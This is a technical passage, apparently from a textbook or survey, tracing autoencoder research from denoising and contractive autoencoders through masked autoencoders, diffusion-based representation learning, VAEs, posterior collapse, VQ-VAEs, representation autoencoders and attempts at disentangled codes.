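The best reconstruction is the noisy input plus the noise variance times the score. Statisticians call this Tweedie's formula. *A noise-corrected Langevin algorithm and sampling by half-denoising* (2024) notes that early accounts credit it to a personal communication from Maurice Tweedie, and that Miyasawa published it independently in 1961. The score in the formula is that of the noisy data, not the clean data (*The Principles of Diffusion Models*, 2025).

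If the data are themselves Gaussian, with variance v in some direction and mean zero, the noisy data have variance v + σ² in that direction. The score there is −y/(v + σ²), so the formula becomes

E[x | y] = y · v/(v + σ²)

With noise of variance 1, the denoiser keeps 4/5, or 0.8, of the noisy value in a direction with variance 4, but only 0.1/1.1, or about 0.09, in a direction with variance 0.1. In the three-measurement example from the linear case, where the variances are 4, 1 and 0.1, the remaining errors are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.09, or 1.39 in total. Copying the noisy input would leave an error of 3. The denoiser largely preserves directions in which the data vary much more than the noise and suppresses the others. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) points out that it reduces directions with no variance to zero immediately.

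The formula determines the reconstruction but not the code, because a sufficiently flexible decoder can still undo any invertible mixing of the latents, as in a plain autoencoder. The edge detectors must therefore have depended partly on the architecture. With a single layer of sigmoid latents, a linear decoder generally cannot undo mixing that happens before the sigmoid. But the plain autoencoder had the same architecture and learned nothing recognisable, so the architecture alone was not enough.

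### Penalising sensitivity directly

A denoising autoencoder learns to ignore small disturbances by seeing many examples of them. Rifai, Vincent and colleagues (2011), in *Contractive Auto-Encoders*, instead added a penalty on how strongly the code responds to small changes in the input:

L = average of [ ‖x − g(f(x))‖² + λ Σᵢⱼ (∂zⱼ/∂xᵢ)² ]

Each derivative measures how much latent j changes when input i changes slightly. On its own, the penalty would make the code constant. Reconstruction prevents this because the decoder needs different codes to reconstruct neighbouring training examples. The code therefore stays sensitive to changes along the surface near which the data lie and becomes insensitive to changes in other directions. Rifai and colleagues also made the encoder and decoder share their weights, which stopped the encoder from lowering the penalty just by shrinking the whole code.

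With a linear encoder, this penalty is the same as an L2 penalty on the encoder's weights. With a sigmoid encoder, the penalty also falls when latents move close to 0 or 1, where the sigmoid is almost flat. The penalty on latent j is proportional to (zⱼ(1 − zⱼ))², which is about 28 times smaller at 0.95 than at 0.5 for the same weights.

On MNIST, 86 per cent of the latents in the contractive code were below 0.05 or above 0.95 for a typical image, compared with 18 per cent for an autoencoder trained with Gaussian noise. Very different codes can still support good classification, just as they can support good reconstruction. After training on labels, the two networks had almost the same test error, 1.14 and 1.18 per cent, compared with 1.78 per cent for a plain autoencoder.

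Rifai and colleagues expected their method to produce better codes than denoising because it acts on the encoder, the part that a classifier uses. The results only partly supported this. Two contractive layers beat three denoising layers on several tasks, but on bg-img-rot their error was 45.23 per cent, compared with 43.76 for denoising.

Alain and Bengio (2012), in *What Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn from the Data Generating Distribution*, connected the two methods. Let r(x) = g(f(x)) be the whole reconstruction function. They showed that for small Gaussian noise, the denoising loss is approximately

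average of [ ‖r(x) − x‖² + σ² Σᵢⱼ (∂rⱼ/∂xᵢ)² ]

Training a denoising autoencoder with a little noise is therefore nearly the same as adding a contractive penalty on the whole reconstruction, weighted by the noise variance. They also proved that the best reconstruction function r under either loss approaches x + σ² ∇ log p(x) as σ goes to zero. The term ∇ log p(x) is the score of the clean data, so a trained autoencoder can be used to estimate the shape of the data's density without a formula for it.

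The approximation holds only when the noise is small. For Gaussian data with variance 0.1 and noise variance 0.01, the exact factor is 0.91 and the approximation gives 0.90. With noise variance 1, the exact factor is 0.09 and the approximation gives −9.

Alain and Bengio's result also showed that an improbable input can have a low reconstruction error. The difference between r(x) and x is proportional to the score, which is zero at the peaks of the density and also at the bottom of its valleys. If the data form two equal clusters, an ideal denoiser leaves the point halfway between them unchanged, although hardly any data lie there. Many researchers had assumed that a low error marks a probable input, and Bengio (2013) acknowledges in *Deep Learning of Representations* that he had assumed this too.

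By then, the original reason for stacking denoising autoencoders had largely disappeared. Bengio reports that researchers could now train deep networks directly on labels if they chose the size of the starting weights carefully, and that using units with the output max(0, a) instead of a sigmoid also helped. Training this way worked especially well with large amounts of labelled data.

### Hiding most of an image

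Masking was later used on a much larger scale, first with text. BERT, a language model from 2018, learned by predicting missing words, typically 15 per cent of the text. He, Chen and colleagues argued in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (2021) that images need far more masking, because a model can easily fill a small gap from its surroundings without recognising any objects.

The autoencoder uses a Vision Transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and combines information across them. An image of 224 by 224 pixels gives 196 patches of 16 by 16. The program hides a random 75 per cent of the patches and gives the encoder only the remaining 49. A smaller decoder receives the codes for these 49, with placeholders for the hidden patches, and predicts the missing pixels. Leaving the placeholders out of the encoder made training 2.8 times as fast. It also improved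 the code, because placeholders do not occur in real images and the encoder never had to process them.

He and colleagues tested the masked autoencoder on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs. A large network classified 84.9 per cent of test images correctly when it started from the autoencoder's weights and then trained on the labels, compared with 82.5 per cent when it trained from scratch. Their largest network reached 87.8 per cent, the best result at the time without additional training data.

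The code itself did less well in a linear probe, which keeps the encoder fixed and trains only a linear classifier on top of it, using the labels. Accuracy was 73.5 per cent, rising to 81.0 per cent when the last of the encoder's 24 blocks was also trained. Much of the information about what an image showed was therefore present in the code, but not in a form that a linear classifier could use.

MoCo v3 is a contrastive method, meaning it trains an encoder to give similar codes to two altered versions of one image and different codes to different images. It did better than the masked autoencoder in the linear probe but worse when one or more blocks were fine-tuned.

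The decoder's depth also affected how usable the code was. With one decoder block instead of eight, linear probe accuracy fell from 73.5 to 65.5 per cent, while accuracy after full training on labels hardly changed. He and colleagues explain that the last layers of an autoencoder specialise in reconstruction. If the decoder is too shallow to do this, the encoder's last layers must, and their output becomes less useful for recognition.

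### Do diffusion models learn good codes?

Removing Gaussian noise became the basis of diffusion models, which generate images. A diffusion model is a denoising network trained on many noise levels, from almost none to almost pure noise. It generates an image by starting from random noise and removing the noise step by step. This can work because each denoising step moves the image towards regions where the noisy data are denser, as Tweedie's formula shows. Most diffusion models predict the noise instead of the clean image, but either can be calculated from the other because the noisy input is known.

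Diffusion models produce convincing images, so they might also learn good codes. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Deconstructing Denoising Diffusion Models for Self-Supervised Learning*, tested this by turning a diffusion model back into a classical denoising autoencoder one change at a time. Their starting model worked on images compressed by another autoencoder. A linear probe on the starting model's encoder half reached 57.5 per cent accuracy on ImageNet.

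First they adapted the model to learning codes. They stopped giving it class labels during training, removed two parts of the compressor's training loss, and shifted training towards less noisy images. Linear-probe accuracy rose to 63.4 per cent even though the generated images became much worse, so the model's ability to generate good images was a poor guide to the quality of its code. The Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures the statistical difference between generated and real images, rose from 11.6 to 93.2.

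The choice of space for the noise mattered far more. Each patch of 16 by 16 colour pixels contains 768 numbers. When Chen and colleagues added noise directly to these numbers, the linear probe reached only 23.6 per cent. When they first used PCA to reduce each patch to a few coordinates and added the noise there, it reached 65.1 per cent. Other ways of compressing the patches worked about equally well, and the best size was 16 or 32 numbers per patch.

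A likely reason is that a network can remove much of the noise on individual pixels by averaging nearby pixels. Noise in the main PCA coordinates changes the coarse content of a whole patch, so the network has to use the rest of the image to repair it. Masking whole patches has a similar effect.

Most of the remaining diffusion components were unnecessary. A version that predicted the original image directly from a noisy one reached 64.5 per cent, and 61.5 per cent with a single noise level. Chen and colleagues conclude that the useful codes come mainly from denoising, not from the gradual diffusion process.

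With a larger encoder and longer training, the simplified autoencoder reached 75.0 per cent in the linear probe, compared with 75.8 for the masked autoencoder and 77.6 for MoCo v3. After full training on labels, the masked autoencoder led with 85.9 per cent, followed by the simplified one at 84.7 and MoCo v3 at 84.1. The masked autoencoder also took less compute to train because its encoder processed only the visible patches.

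Denoising is still used for pretraining, but mainly in the form of masking. Chen and colleagues describe masked prediction of text and image patches as arguably the most successful descendant of the 2008 method for learning codes, while additive noise dominates image generation. Researchers are still studying how good the codes inside diffusion models are, as in *Evaluating the Representation Space of Diffusion Models via Self-Supervised Principles* (2026). In the 2024 results, additive noise can come close to masking if the noise disturbs the coarse content of an image, but it does not surpass masking.

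## Variational autoencoders, from 2013

A variational autoencoder (VAE) adds noise to the code, rather than to the input as a denoising autoencoder does, and uses a penalty to keep the codes close to a simple distribution fixed in advance. Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, and Rezende, Mohamed and Wierstra (2014), in *Stochastic Backpropagation and Approximate Inference in Deep Generative Models*, developed the method at the same time. Both groups started from the statistical problem of training a model in which hidden variables generate the data.

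### A model with hidden variables

The model assumes each data point arises in two steps. First, a code z is drawn from a prior distribution p(z). The latents are usually independent, each following a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The decoder then turns z into a distribution over inputs, p(x | z), such as a normal distribution centred on g(z) with variance s² in every direction. After training, the model can generate new data by drawing z from the prior and decoding it.

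Training should make the real data probable under this model. The probability of an input is an average over all the codes that might have produced it:

p(x) = ∫ p(z) p(x | z) dz

If the decoder is a neural network, this integral has no closed form. Estimating it from random codes works poorly because hardly any of them decode to anything like x. It would help to know the posterior, p(z | x), which is the distribution over codes that could have produced x. But by Bayes' rule, the posterior equals p(z) p(x | z)/p(x), and the denominator is the same integral.

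Kingma and Welling train an encoder to approximate the posterior. For each input x, the encoder gives a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for every latent. These define a distribution q(z | x) over codes instead of a single code.

### The evidence lower bound

The KL divergence, which already appeared as a sparsity penalty, measures how far q is from another distribution p:

D(q‖p) = average under q of log(q(z)/p(z))

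It is zero if the two are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

For any code z, p(x) equals p(x, z)/p(z | x). Taking logarithms, adding and subtracting log q(z | x), and averaging over codes drawn from q gives

log p(x) = E_q[log p(x, z) − log q(z | x)] + D(q(z | x)‖p(z | x))

The last term cannot be negative, so the first is a lower bound on log p(x). Statisticians call p(x) the evidence, and the bound is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. Since p(x, z) = p(z) p(x | z), it can also take the form

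ELBO = E_q[log p(x | z)] − D(q(z | x)‖p(z))

The unknown posterior has disappeared, and everything left can be computed or estimated. With a bell-curve decoder of fixed variance s², maximising the ELBO means minimising

L = average of [ ‖x − g(z)‖²/(2s²) + D(q(z | x)‖p(z)) ]

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes information in the code, because its average over the data is at least the number of nats that the code carries about the input. The variance s² sets the relative weight of the two terms. A smaller s² gives more weight to the reconstruction error, so training favors a code that carries more information in order to reduce that error. A later variant, the β-VAE, adjusts the weighting directly by multiplying the second term by a constant.

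For a bell-curve encoder and the usual prior, the price has an exact formula, summed over the latents:

D = ½ Σ (μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²)

A latent with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5 has a KL penalty of ½(1 + 0.25 − 1 + 1.386), or about 0.82 nats. Moving the mean away from 0 contributes 0.5, and making the distribution narrower than the prior contributes 0.32. A latent with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for every input has no penalty, but it carries no information.

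### Training through a random draw

The code is now a random draw, and back-propagation needs to know how the loss changes when the encoder's weights change. Kingma and Welling note that the standard estimate of this effect varies too much from draw to draw to be practical. Their solution, the reparameterisation trick, moves the randomness out of the way:

1. The encoder computes μ and σ from the input.
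2. The program draws a number ε from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, which does not depend on any weights.
3. It calculates the latent as z = μ + σε.
4. The decoder reconstructs the input from z, and the program computes the loss.
5. Back-propagation treats ε as a constant, so z changes by 1 per unit of μ and by ε per unit of σ.

If μ = 1, σ = 0.5 and ε = −0.6, for example, then z is 0.7. Raising μ by 0.01 raises z to 0.71, and raising σ by 0.01 instead lowers z to 0.694. Kingma and Welling found that one draw of ε per input was enough if each training step used a batch of about 100 inputs.

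### What the noise and the prior do to the code

Because the code for an input is sampled randomly each time, the decoder has to reconstruct the input from any code in the region where its samples fall. Where the regions for two inputs overlap, the best reconstruction is a compromise between them, and the error is small only if the inputs are alike. Training therefore leads nearby codes to decode to similar outputs.

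Without the prior, the encoder could avoid the effect of the noise by making its distributions very narrow or moving them far apart. The KL term penalizes both. A standard deviation of 0.01 adds 4.1 nats to the loss, and a mean of 10 adds 50. Rezende and colleagues found that they also had to add noise to the encoder's input, much as in a denoising autoencoder, for it to handle new data well.

The KL term also determines how many latents the code uses. The earlier example had three uncorrelated measurements with variances 4, 1 and 0.1. Suppose a linear VAE has one latent for each and a decoder variance s² of 0.5, so that a squared error of 1 adds 1 nat to the loss. Leaving x₂ out of the code adds 1 nat on average. The best latent for x₂ halves the error and adds 0.35 nats of KL, which lowers the total to 0.85. Encoding x₁ lowers the loss much more, from 4 nats to 1.54. Leaving out x₃ adds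 only 0.1 nats. Halving its error would save 0.05 nats but add at least 0.35 nats of KL, so the loss is lowest when the third latent stays at mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and the decoder ignores it.

### Posterior collapse

Posterior collapse occurs when the encoder's distribution for a latent is close to the prior for nearly every input. Lucas, Tucker and colleagues (2019) worked out when this happens in the linear case in *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse*. The model uses a latent for a principal direction with variance v only if v exceeds the decoder variance s². That latent's KL divergence from the prior then averages ½ log(v/s²) nats. If s² rises from 0.5 to 2 in the example, the model stops encoding x₂ as well. Above 4 it encodes nothing, which matches the threshold for complete collapse that Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derived in *Posterior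 Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders*.

The L2 penalty that Kunin and colleagues studied leaves the code free to rotate, but Lucas and colleagues proved that the best linear VAE has the individual principal directions as its decoder columns, provided their variances differ. The linear VAE rules out other rotations because its encoder's noise is independent in each latent. If the code for x₁ and x₂ rotates by 45 degrees, the true posterior for the two latents becomes correlated, and the encoder can no longer match it. In the example with s² = 0.5, this lowers the ELBO by 0.22 nats per input. The proof does not extend to nonlinear encoders in general, and whether their latents line up with separate properties of the data became a separate research question.

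Lucas and colleagues showed that the KL term does not fully explain collapse, though many researchers had blamed it because it directly rewards latents that match the prior. The exact log p(x) has no KL term, but it also has local maxima with collapsed latents if s² is fixed too high, and in the linear case the ELBO adds no new ones. If s² is learned too, these maxima become saddle points, which training can escape. Many public implementations fixed s² at 1.

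Lucas and colleagues then trained nonlinear VAEs with 200 latents on handwritten digits. They counted a latent as collapsed if its KL divergence from the prior was below 0.01 nats for at least 99 per cent of inputs. With s² fixed at 10, 90 per cent of the latents collapsed, compared with 27 per cent at 1 and none at 0.01. But the model without collapse was worse than the one trained at 1. Even after the researchers readjusted s² for the finished networks, its ELBO was −2,091, compared with −1,018. The best model learned s² during training, starting from 1, and 48 per cent of its latents collapsed. When training started from 10 instead, 74 per cent collapsed and the ELBO was slightly worse, so learning the variance did not remove every bad solution.

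Other remedies act on the KL term:

- Annealing raises the weight of the term gradually from 0 to 1. Lucas and colleagues found that the latents typically collapsed again once the weight reached 1.
- Free bits ignores the term for any latent that costs less than a set amount. It reportedly makes training less stable.
- Delta-VAEs restrict the prior and the encoder to distributions that can never match exactly, so every latent has to carry some information.

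*λ-VAE* (2026) lists more fixes, such as richer encoder distributions, and proposes another, equalising variances, so the problem is still open after more than ten years.

One important cause that the linear analysis doesn't cover is a powerful decoder that predicts each pixel or word from the ones before it. Such a decoder can model the data well without any code, so using the code increases the KL penalty and barely improves reconstruction.

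### Codes made of discrete symbols

The VQ-VAE (vector-quantised VAE) avoids this by making the KL term constant. *Neural Discrete Representation Learning* (van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu, 2017) replaced the continuous distribution of codes with a choice from a codebook of K vectors. The encoder outputs a vector, and the decoder receives the nearest codebook vector in its place. If the prior gives every entry the same probability, the KL term is always log K, so leaving the code unused does not reduce it. With 512 entries, the term is 6.24 nats, or 9 bits.

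In the terms used for sparse codes, each choice activates a single atom at a fixed strength. The dictionary still has to be learned, and picking the nearest vector has no useful gradient, because a small change in the encoder's output usually leaves the choice the same. Van den Oord and colleagues therefore copy the gradient from the decoder's input straight to the encoder's output, as if the replacement had not happened. The codebook vectors receive no gradient from the reconstruction error this way, so the loss needs two more terms:

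L = reconstruction error + ‖sg[z_e] − e‖² + β‖z_e − sg[e]‖²

Here z_e is the encoder's output, e is the nearest codebook vector, and sg means that training treats the bracketed quantity as a constant. If z_e is (1.6, 0.4) and the nearest codebook vector is (2, 0), the second term moves the codebook vector towards (1.6, 0.4) and the third moves the encoder's output towards (2, 0). The third term stops the encoder's outputs from growing faster than the codebook can follow. Van den Oord and colleagues set β to 0.25 and found that values from 0.1 to 2 gave similar results. *Generative Models* (2026) explains that a running average can replace the second term, with each codebook vector set to the running average of the encoder outputs assigned to it.

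One symbol carries very little information about an image, so the encoder produces a grid of them. A 128 by 128 colour image became a 32 by 32 grid of symbols, which takes up nearly 43 times fewer bits, and the reconstructions looked only slightly blurrier. On small photographs, the upper bound on the number of bits needed per colour value was 4.67, compared with 4.51 for an ordinary VAE and 5.14 for an earlier method with discrete codes. A second VQ-VAE with a powerful pixel-by-pixel decoder still used its code, even though the code had only 27 bits for a whole scene from a video game environment.

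Neighbouring symbols in a VQ-VAE's grid depend on each other, so drawing symbols at random from the uniform prior would not give a sensible image. Van den Oord and colleagues therefore trained a second network, after the VQ-VAE, to model the grids. To generate an image, this network produces a new grid and the decoder turns it into pixels.

### Compression for image and video generators

This two-stage approach is now the standard way to generate images, sound and video, according to *Generative modelling in latent space* (2025). An autoencoder compresses the data, and a generator, today usually a diffusion model, works on the compressed codes. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) established the approach for diffusion models. Its best-known autoencoder, SD-VAE, reduces the number of values 48-fold by turning an image of 256 by 256 pixels into a grid of 32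 by 32 positions with four numbers each.

These autoencoders keep little of the original theory. The 2021 paper gives the KL term a weight of about one millionth, just enough to stop the codes from growing arbitrarily large. The generator learns how the codes are distributed, so the codes no longer need to match a simple prior. The reconstruction loss has also changed. Black Forest Labs, which makes the FLUX image generators, describes a mixture of pixel error, a perceptual loss that compares features from another network, and an adversarial loss, for which a further network learns to tell reconstructions from originals. The resulting code preserves what people notice without storing noise they cannot see.

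Working on VAE codes instead of pixels saves image generators computation and also helps them learn. *An Empirical Study of Training Pixel-Space Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) compared the two approaches under identical large-scale settings. The generator working on VAE codes learned the structure of images and their match with the text much faster, and its final images were better.

For video, the autoencoder also compresses time, which the survey *Joint and Cross-Modal Video-Audio Generation and Editing* (2026) found to be the dominant choice in recent models. The VAE of the video generator Wan2.1 reduces width and height by a factor of 8 and time by a factor of 4, and stores 16 numbers per position (*Latent Bridge*, 2026). For long clips, this again gives about 48 times fewer numbers. HunyuanVideo 1.5 reduces width and height by a factor of 16 and stores 32 numbers per position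 (*FrameForge*, 2026), which works out to about 96 times fewer.

### Replacing the encoder

A code trained to reconstruct pixels does not necessarily make the content of an image easy to read. In *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2025) found that a linear probe on SD-VAE's codes reached about 8 per cent accuracy on ImageNet. They proposed the representation autoencoder (RAE), which uses a fixed encoder already trained for recognition and trains only a decoder to turn its codes back into pixels.

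Many researchers had expected such encoders to discard too much detail. The table compares four encoders by reconstruction FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance between reconstructed and original images, so lower is better. DINOv2 was trained on images alone and SigLIP 2 on images with text. MAE is the masked autoencoder of He and colleagues.

| Encoder | Reconstruction FID | Linear probe accuracy (%) |
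|---|---|---|
| SD-VAE | 0.62 | 8.0 |
| MAE | 0.16 | 68.0 |
| SigLIP 2 | 0.53 | 79.1 |
| DINOv2 | 0.49 | 84.5 |

MAE gave by far the best reconstructions, but DINOv2 gave the best generated images.

At first, generation failed. A large diffusion model reached an FID of 7.13 on SD-VAE codes but only 23.08 on DINOv2 codes. The DINOv2 code has 256 positions with 768 numbers each, exactly as many numbers as the image itself, and standard diffusion models were designed for much smaller codes. Zheng and colleagues made three changes:

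- The generator must carry at least 768 numbers per position internally. Diffusion adds noise in all 768 directions, and a narrower network cannot output a prediction that covers them all. Their theorem says that a network half as wide must leave at least half the loss when it trains on a single image, and the measured loss was 0.52.
- Training needs more noise. The same amount of noise destroys less information when it is spread over more numbers, because the network can combine them. Their rule moves a noise level of 0.5, on a scale from 0 for clean to 1 for pure noise, to about 0.87. This reduced the FID from 23.08 to 4.81.
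- The decoder trains on codes with added noise, because generated codes are never quite exact. The FID fell to 4.28, while the reconstruction FID rose from 0.49 to 0.57.

The third change adds back the noise that a VAE has in its code from the start. With an added wide output module and longer training, the FID reached 1.51, or 1.13 when a second, weaker model guided the generation. The code's organisation mattered as well as its size, since the same two generators did far worse on raw pixels cut into patches of 768 numbers, with FIDs of 51.09 and 30.56.

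Tong, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders*, repeated the comparison for text-to-image generation, using an RAE built on SigLIP 2 and the VAE from FLUX. The RAE did better at every generator size from 0.5 to 9.8 billion weights. In one comparison, the generator using the RAE learned four times as fast on GenEval, a test of whether images match the details of a prompt, and scored 49.5 against 39.6. These figures don't account for the encoder's earlier training. When the researchers continued training on a small set of high-quality images, the VAE-based model began to deteriorate badly after 64 passes through the data, while the RAE-based one declined only slightly over 256.

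The FLUX VAE still gave better reconstructions, with a reconstruction FID of 0.288 on ImageNet against 0.435 for the RAE. The gap was widest for images of text, at 0.638 against 1.621. Singh, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Baselines with Representation Autoencoders*, found that much of the missing detail was still present in the encoder's earlier layers. Adding up the outputs of the last 23 layers instead of using only the final one reduced the reconstruction FID from 0.60 to 0.18 without further training of the encoder. But it made images generated without guidance worse, raising their FID from about 1.5 to 3.01. With guidance, adding up seven layers worked best and gave an FID of 1.06. Their full method needed 35 passes through ImageNet to reach an unguided FID of 2, compared with 177 for the original RAE and 480 for the fastest earlier method.

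Lost detail mattered more in video. When Singh and colleagues trained models to predict what a moving robot's camera would see, the original RAE produced flicker, such as a building whose number of windows changed between frames. Its Fréchet Video Distance, a similar measure for video, was 312, worse than an earlier model's 201. Singh and colleagues' version scored 106.

Retraining the encoder for reconstruction also recovers detail, but Feng, Xu and colleagues found in *On the Diffusibility of High-Dimensional Latents* (2026) that it makes the codes vary in fewer effective dimensions, which affects generation. Having the generator predict the clean code, instead of a mixture of code and noise, consistently improved results.

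Representation autoencoders (RAEs) have not displaced VAEs. In October 2026, *SpeeDiff* still described VAEs as a fundamental component of image and video generators, and trained one from scratch together with its diffusion model. One practical obstacle for RAEs is the size of their codes. *Latent Bridge* compares 1,024 numbers per position in a video RAE with 16 in Wan2.1. *Pooling Representation Autoencoders for Efficient Diffusion* (2026) tries to reduce the computation by merging the codes of neighbouring patches before generation.

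## Attempts to make each latent mean one thing, from 2017

A linear VAE gives each latent its own principal direction because its encoder adds independent noise to every latent. From 2017, researchers tried to get something similar from nonlinear VAEs. They wanted a disentangled code, in which each latent responds to one of the factors that produced the data and hardly at all to the others. For example, one latent might track an object's size, another its rotation and another its colour. People could read such a code directly, and a simple classifier that had learned to recognise a shape from its latent would keep working when the size or colour changed.

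### A heavier KL term

Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*, tried to get disentangled codes by changing one number in the VAE's loss:

L = average of [ reconstruction loss + β D(q(z | x)‖p(z)) ]

With β = 1 this is the ordinary VAE. A larger β penalises storing information more heavily and pulls the latents harder towards the prior, in which they are independent. Higgins and colleagues expected that, with a larger β, the code with the lowest loss would use a separate latent for each independent factor.

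A latent traversal tests whether each latent means one thing. A program encodes an image, moves one latent from −3 to 3 while holding the others fixed, and decodes each step. In a β-VAE trained on photographs of celebrities, with β = 250, one latent turned the head. In the ordinary VAE, the latent that turned the head also changed the person's expression and apparent gender. For pictures of chairs, with β = 5, different latents controlled the viewing angle, the width and the style of the legs. The decoder also drew an armchair on a round office-chair base, a combination that did not occur in the training data.

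For a numerical test, Higgins and colleagues made the dataset now known as dSprites. Its 737,280 images show a heart, an oval or a square in every combination of 32 horizontal positions, 32 vertical positions, 6 sizes and 40 rotations. The test takes pairs of images that share one factor, such as size, but otherwise vary at random. If one latent encodes size, it should differ little between two images of the same size. A linear classifier predicts the shared factor from the average difference in each latent. Its accuracy was 99.2 per cent for a β-VAE with β = 4, 84.9 per cent for the first ten principal components of the pixels, and 61.6 per cent for an ordinary VAE.

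The heavier KL term makes the reconstruction worse. With a Gaussian decoder, it acts like a larger decoder variance s², so the model stops encoding directions in which the data varies less. Higgins and colleagues likewise found that the images became blurrier and that the model lost some factors that changed only a few pixels. If β is so high that the model uses fewer latents than there are factors, the remaining latents have to mix them.

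Two successors narrowed the penalty. *Disentangling by Factorising* (Kim and Mnih, 2018) introduced FactorVAE, which leaves the KL term at its normal weight and adds a penalty on total correlation, a measure of how far the latents are from being independent across the whole dataset. *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced β-TCVAE, which penalises the same quantity without the extra network FactorVAE uses to estimate it. Kim and Mnih warned that low total correlation is necessary but not sufficient for disentanglement.

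### Mixed latents fit the data equally well

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that independence cannot be enough. Suppose z₁ is the size of an object and z₂ its rotation, and the prior makes them independent bell curves with variance 1. Define two new latents:

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2, u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

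u₁ and u₂ also follow independent bell curves with variance 1, because a round bell curve looks the same after any rotation or reflection. A second decoder can recover z₁ and z₂ from u₁ and u₂ and then do what the first decoder does. The two models give every possible image the same probability, but changing u₁ alters both size and rotation. Someone who has only the images cannot tell which model is right, however many images there are.

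A linear autoencoder has this same freedom to insert a matrix G. A Gaussian prior rules out most choices of G but allows every rotation.

A different prior might seem to solve the problem. If both latents are uniform between 0 and 1, their values fill a square, and rotating it by 45 degrees gives a diamond, so the mixing is visible. But a nonlinear transformation can hide it:

1. Stretch each latent separately so that it follows a bell curve.
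2. Rotate the pair.
3. Undo the stretching.

The inverse normal CDF takes (0.9, 0.5) to (1.28, 0), a 45-degree rotation takes that to (0.91, 0.91), and the normal CDF takes that to (0.82, 0.82). The new latents are again independent and uniform, but each depends on both of the old ones. Locatello and colleagues used this construction to prove that for any prior with independent latents that have a probability density, infinitely many transformations leave the prior unchanged while mixing every latent with every other.

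The result resembles one that Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen proved in 1999 about independent component analysis (ICA), which tries to recover independent signals from mixtures of them. ICA can do this when the mixing is linear and at most one signal follows a bell curve, but the data do not determine the signals if the mixing can be any nonlinear function.

Locatello and colleagues leave open the possibility of disentanglement in practice. Real images may have structure that favours one code, but a method can exploit that structure only by making assumptions about the model and the data beyond independence.

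### An experiment with 12,000 models

The same researchers tested how well existing methods worked without labels. They trained six kinds of VAE, including β-VAE, FactorVAE and β-TCVAE, at six penalty strengths on seven datasets. They repeated each combination with 50 random seeds, for more than 12,000 models in all, and scored each model on six measures of disentanglement.

On average, the choice of method explained 37 per cent of the variance in the scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59 per cent, and the random seed explained the remaining 41 per cent. A lucky run with a poor penalty strength often beat an unlucky run with a good one.

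Researchers could not reliably recognise the good runs without labels, because none of the quantities they could measure, such as the reconstruction error, the evidence lower bound or the total correlation, consistently predicted the disentanglement scores. When Locatello and colleagues picked the best settings on one dataset and used them on another, the resulting model matched or beat a randomly chosen one in only 59.3 per cent of trials. If the measure of disentanglement also changed, this fell to 54.9 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected by chance. When only the seed changed, the figure was 80.7 per cent.

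Higgins and colleagues had suggested choosing β with a few labels or by looking at traversals, but both methods need a person to supply information about the factors. Scores also depend on the measure. Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, trained ten β-VAEs on dSprites. The models averaged 82 per cent on a version of the original test but only 0.19 out of 1 on DCI disentanglement, which measures whether each latent helps predict just one factor. A longer version of the 12,000-model study, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), also reports systematic differences between measures.

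Locatello and colleagues found no evidence that classifiers need fewer labelled examples when trained on more disentangled codes, which had been one of the main hoped-for benefits. They compared each classifier's accuracy after 100 examples with its accuracy after 10,000, and more disentangled codes did not reliably do better. They caution that few of their models were well disentangled, so better-disentangled codes might still show a benefit.

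### Why the latents often line up anyway

β-VAEs produce disentangled codes more often than one would expect if a rotated code fits the prior as well as a disentangled one. Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, traced this to the encoder's independent noise. VAEs use independent noise mainly for convenience, but it makes the loss depend on how the code is rotated, as in a linear VAE.

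They illustrate this with a linear decoder that turns the latents x and y into three outputs, 4x + y, −3x + y and 5x − y. Noise with variances σₓ² and σᵧ² adds an expected error of

50σₓ² + 3σᵧ²

The KL term roughly fixes the product of the two variances, because making either latent more precise adds to the penalty. If the product is 1, the smallest possible error is 2√(50 × 3), or 24.5, which requires little noise on x and much more on y. Rotating the latents by 45 degrees changes the coefficients to 30.5 and 22.5 and raises the smallest error to 52.4, because both latents now affect the output strongly and noise on either one adds a lot of error.

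The best rotation for this decoder is about 5 degrees from the original and gives an error of 23.2. At that angle, the two latents' effects on the output are exactly perpendicular. Rolínek and colleagues proved that this holds generally for a simplified version of the VAE loss. In a nonlinear decoder, the effects become perpendicular around each data point, much as if the VAE performed PCA there.

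They tested the explanation by letting the encoder produce correlated noise. On dSprites, the disentanglement score fell from 0.33 to 0.12, close to the 0.09 of a plain autoencoder. In 2026, Simon and colleagues ran a similar test with an even more flexible encoder distribution, and the DCI score fell from 0.19 to 0.10 on dSprites and from 0.53 to 0.18 on 3DShapes, a dataset of simple coloured objects. Both experiments left the prior and the KL term unchanged, so the pressure towards independence does not by itself explain the alignment.

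The mechanism finds meaningful factors only if they change the pixels in perpendicular directions and with different strengths. If two factors change the image equally strongly, their effects stay perpendicular under every rotation, so the loss is the same for all of them.

### Information that fixes the latents

Additional information about each input can rule out the mixed codes. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2019) proposed the identifiable VAE, or iVAE, which also uses an observed variable such as a class label or the time of a recording. The latents must be independent within each class or at each time, but their distributions can differ between classes or times.

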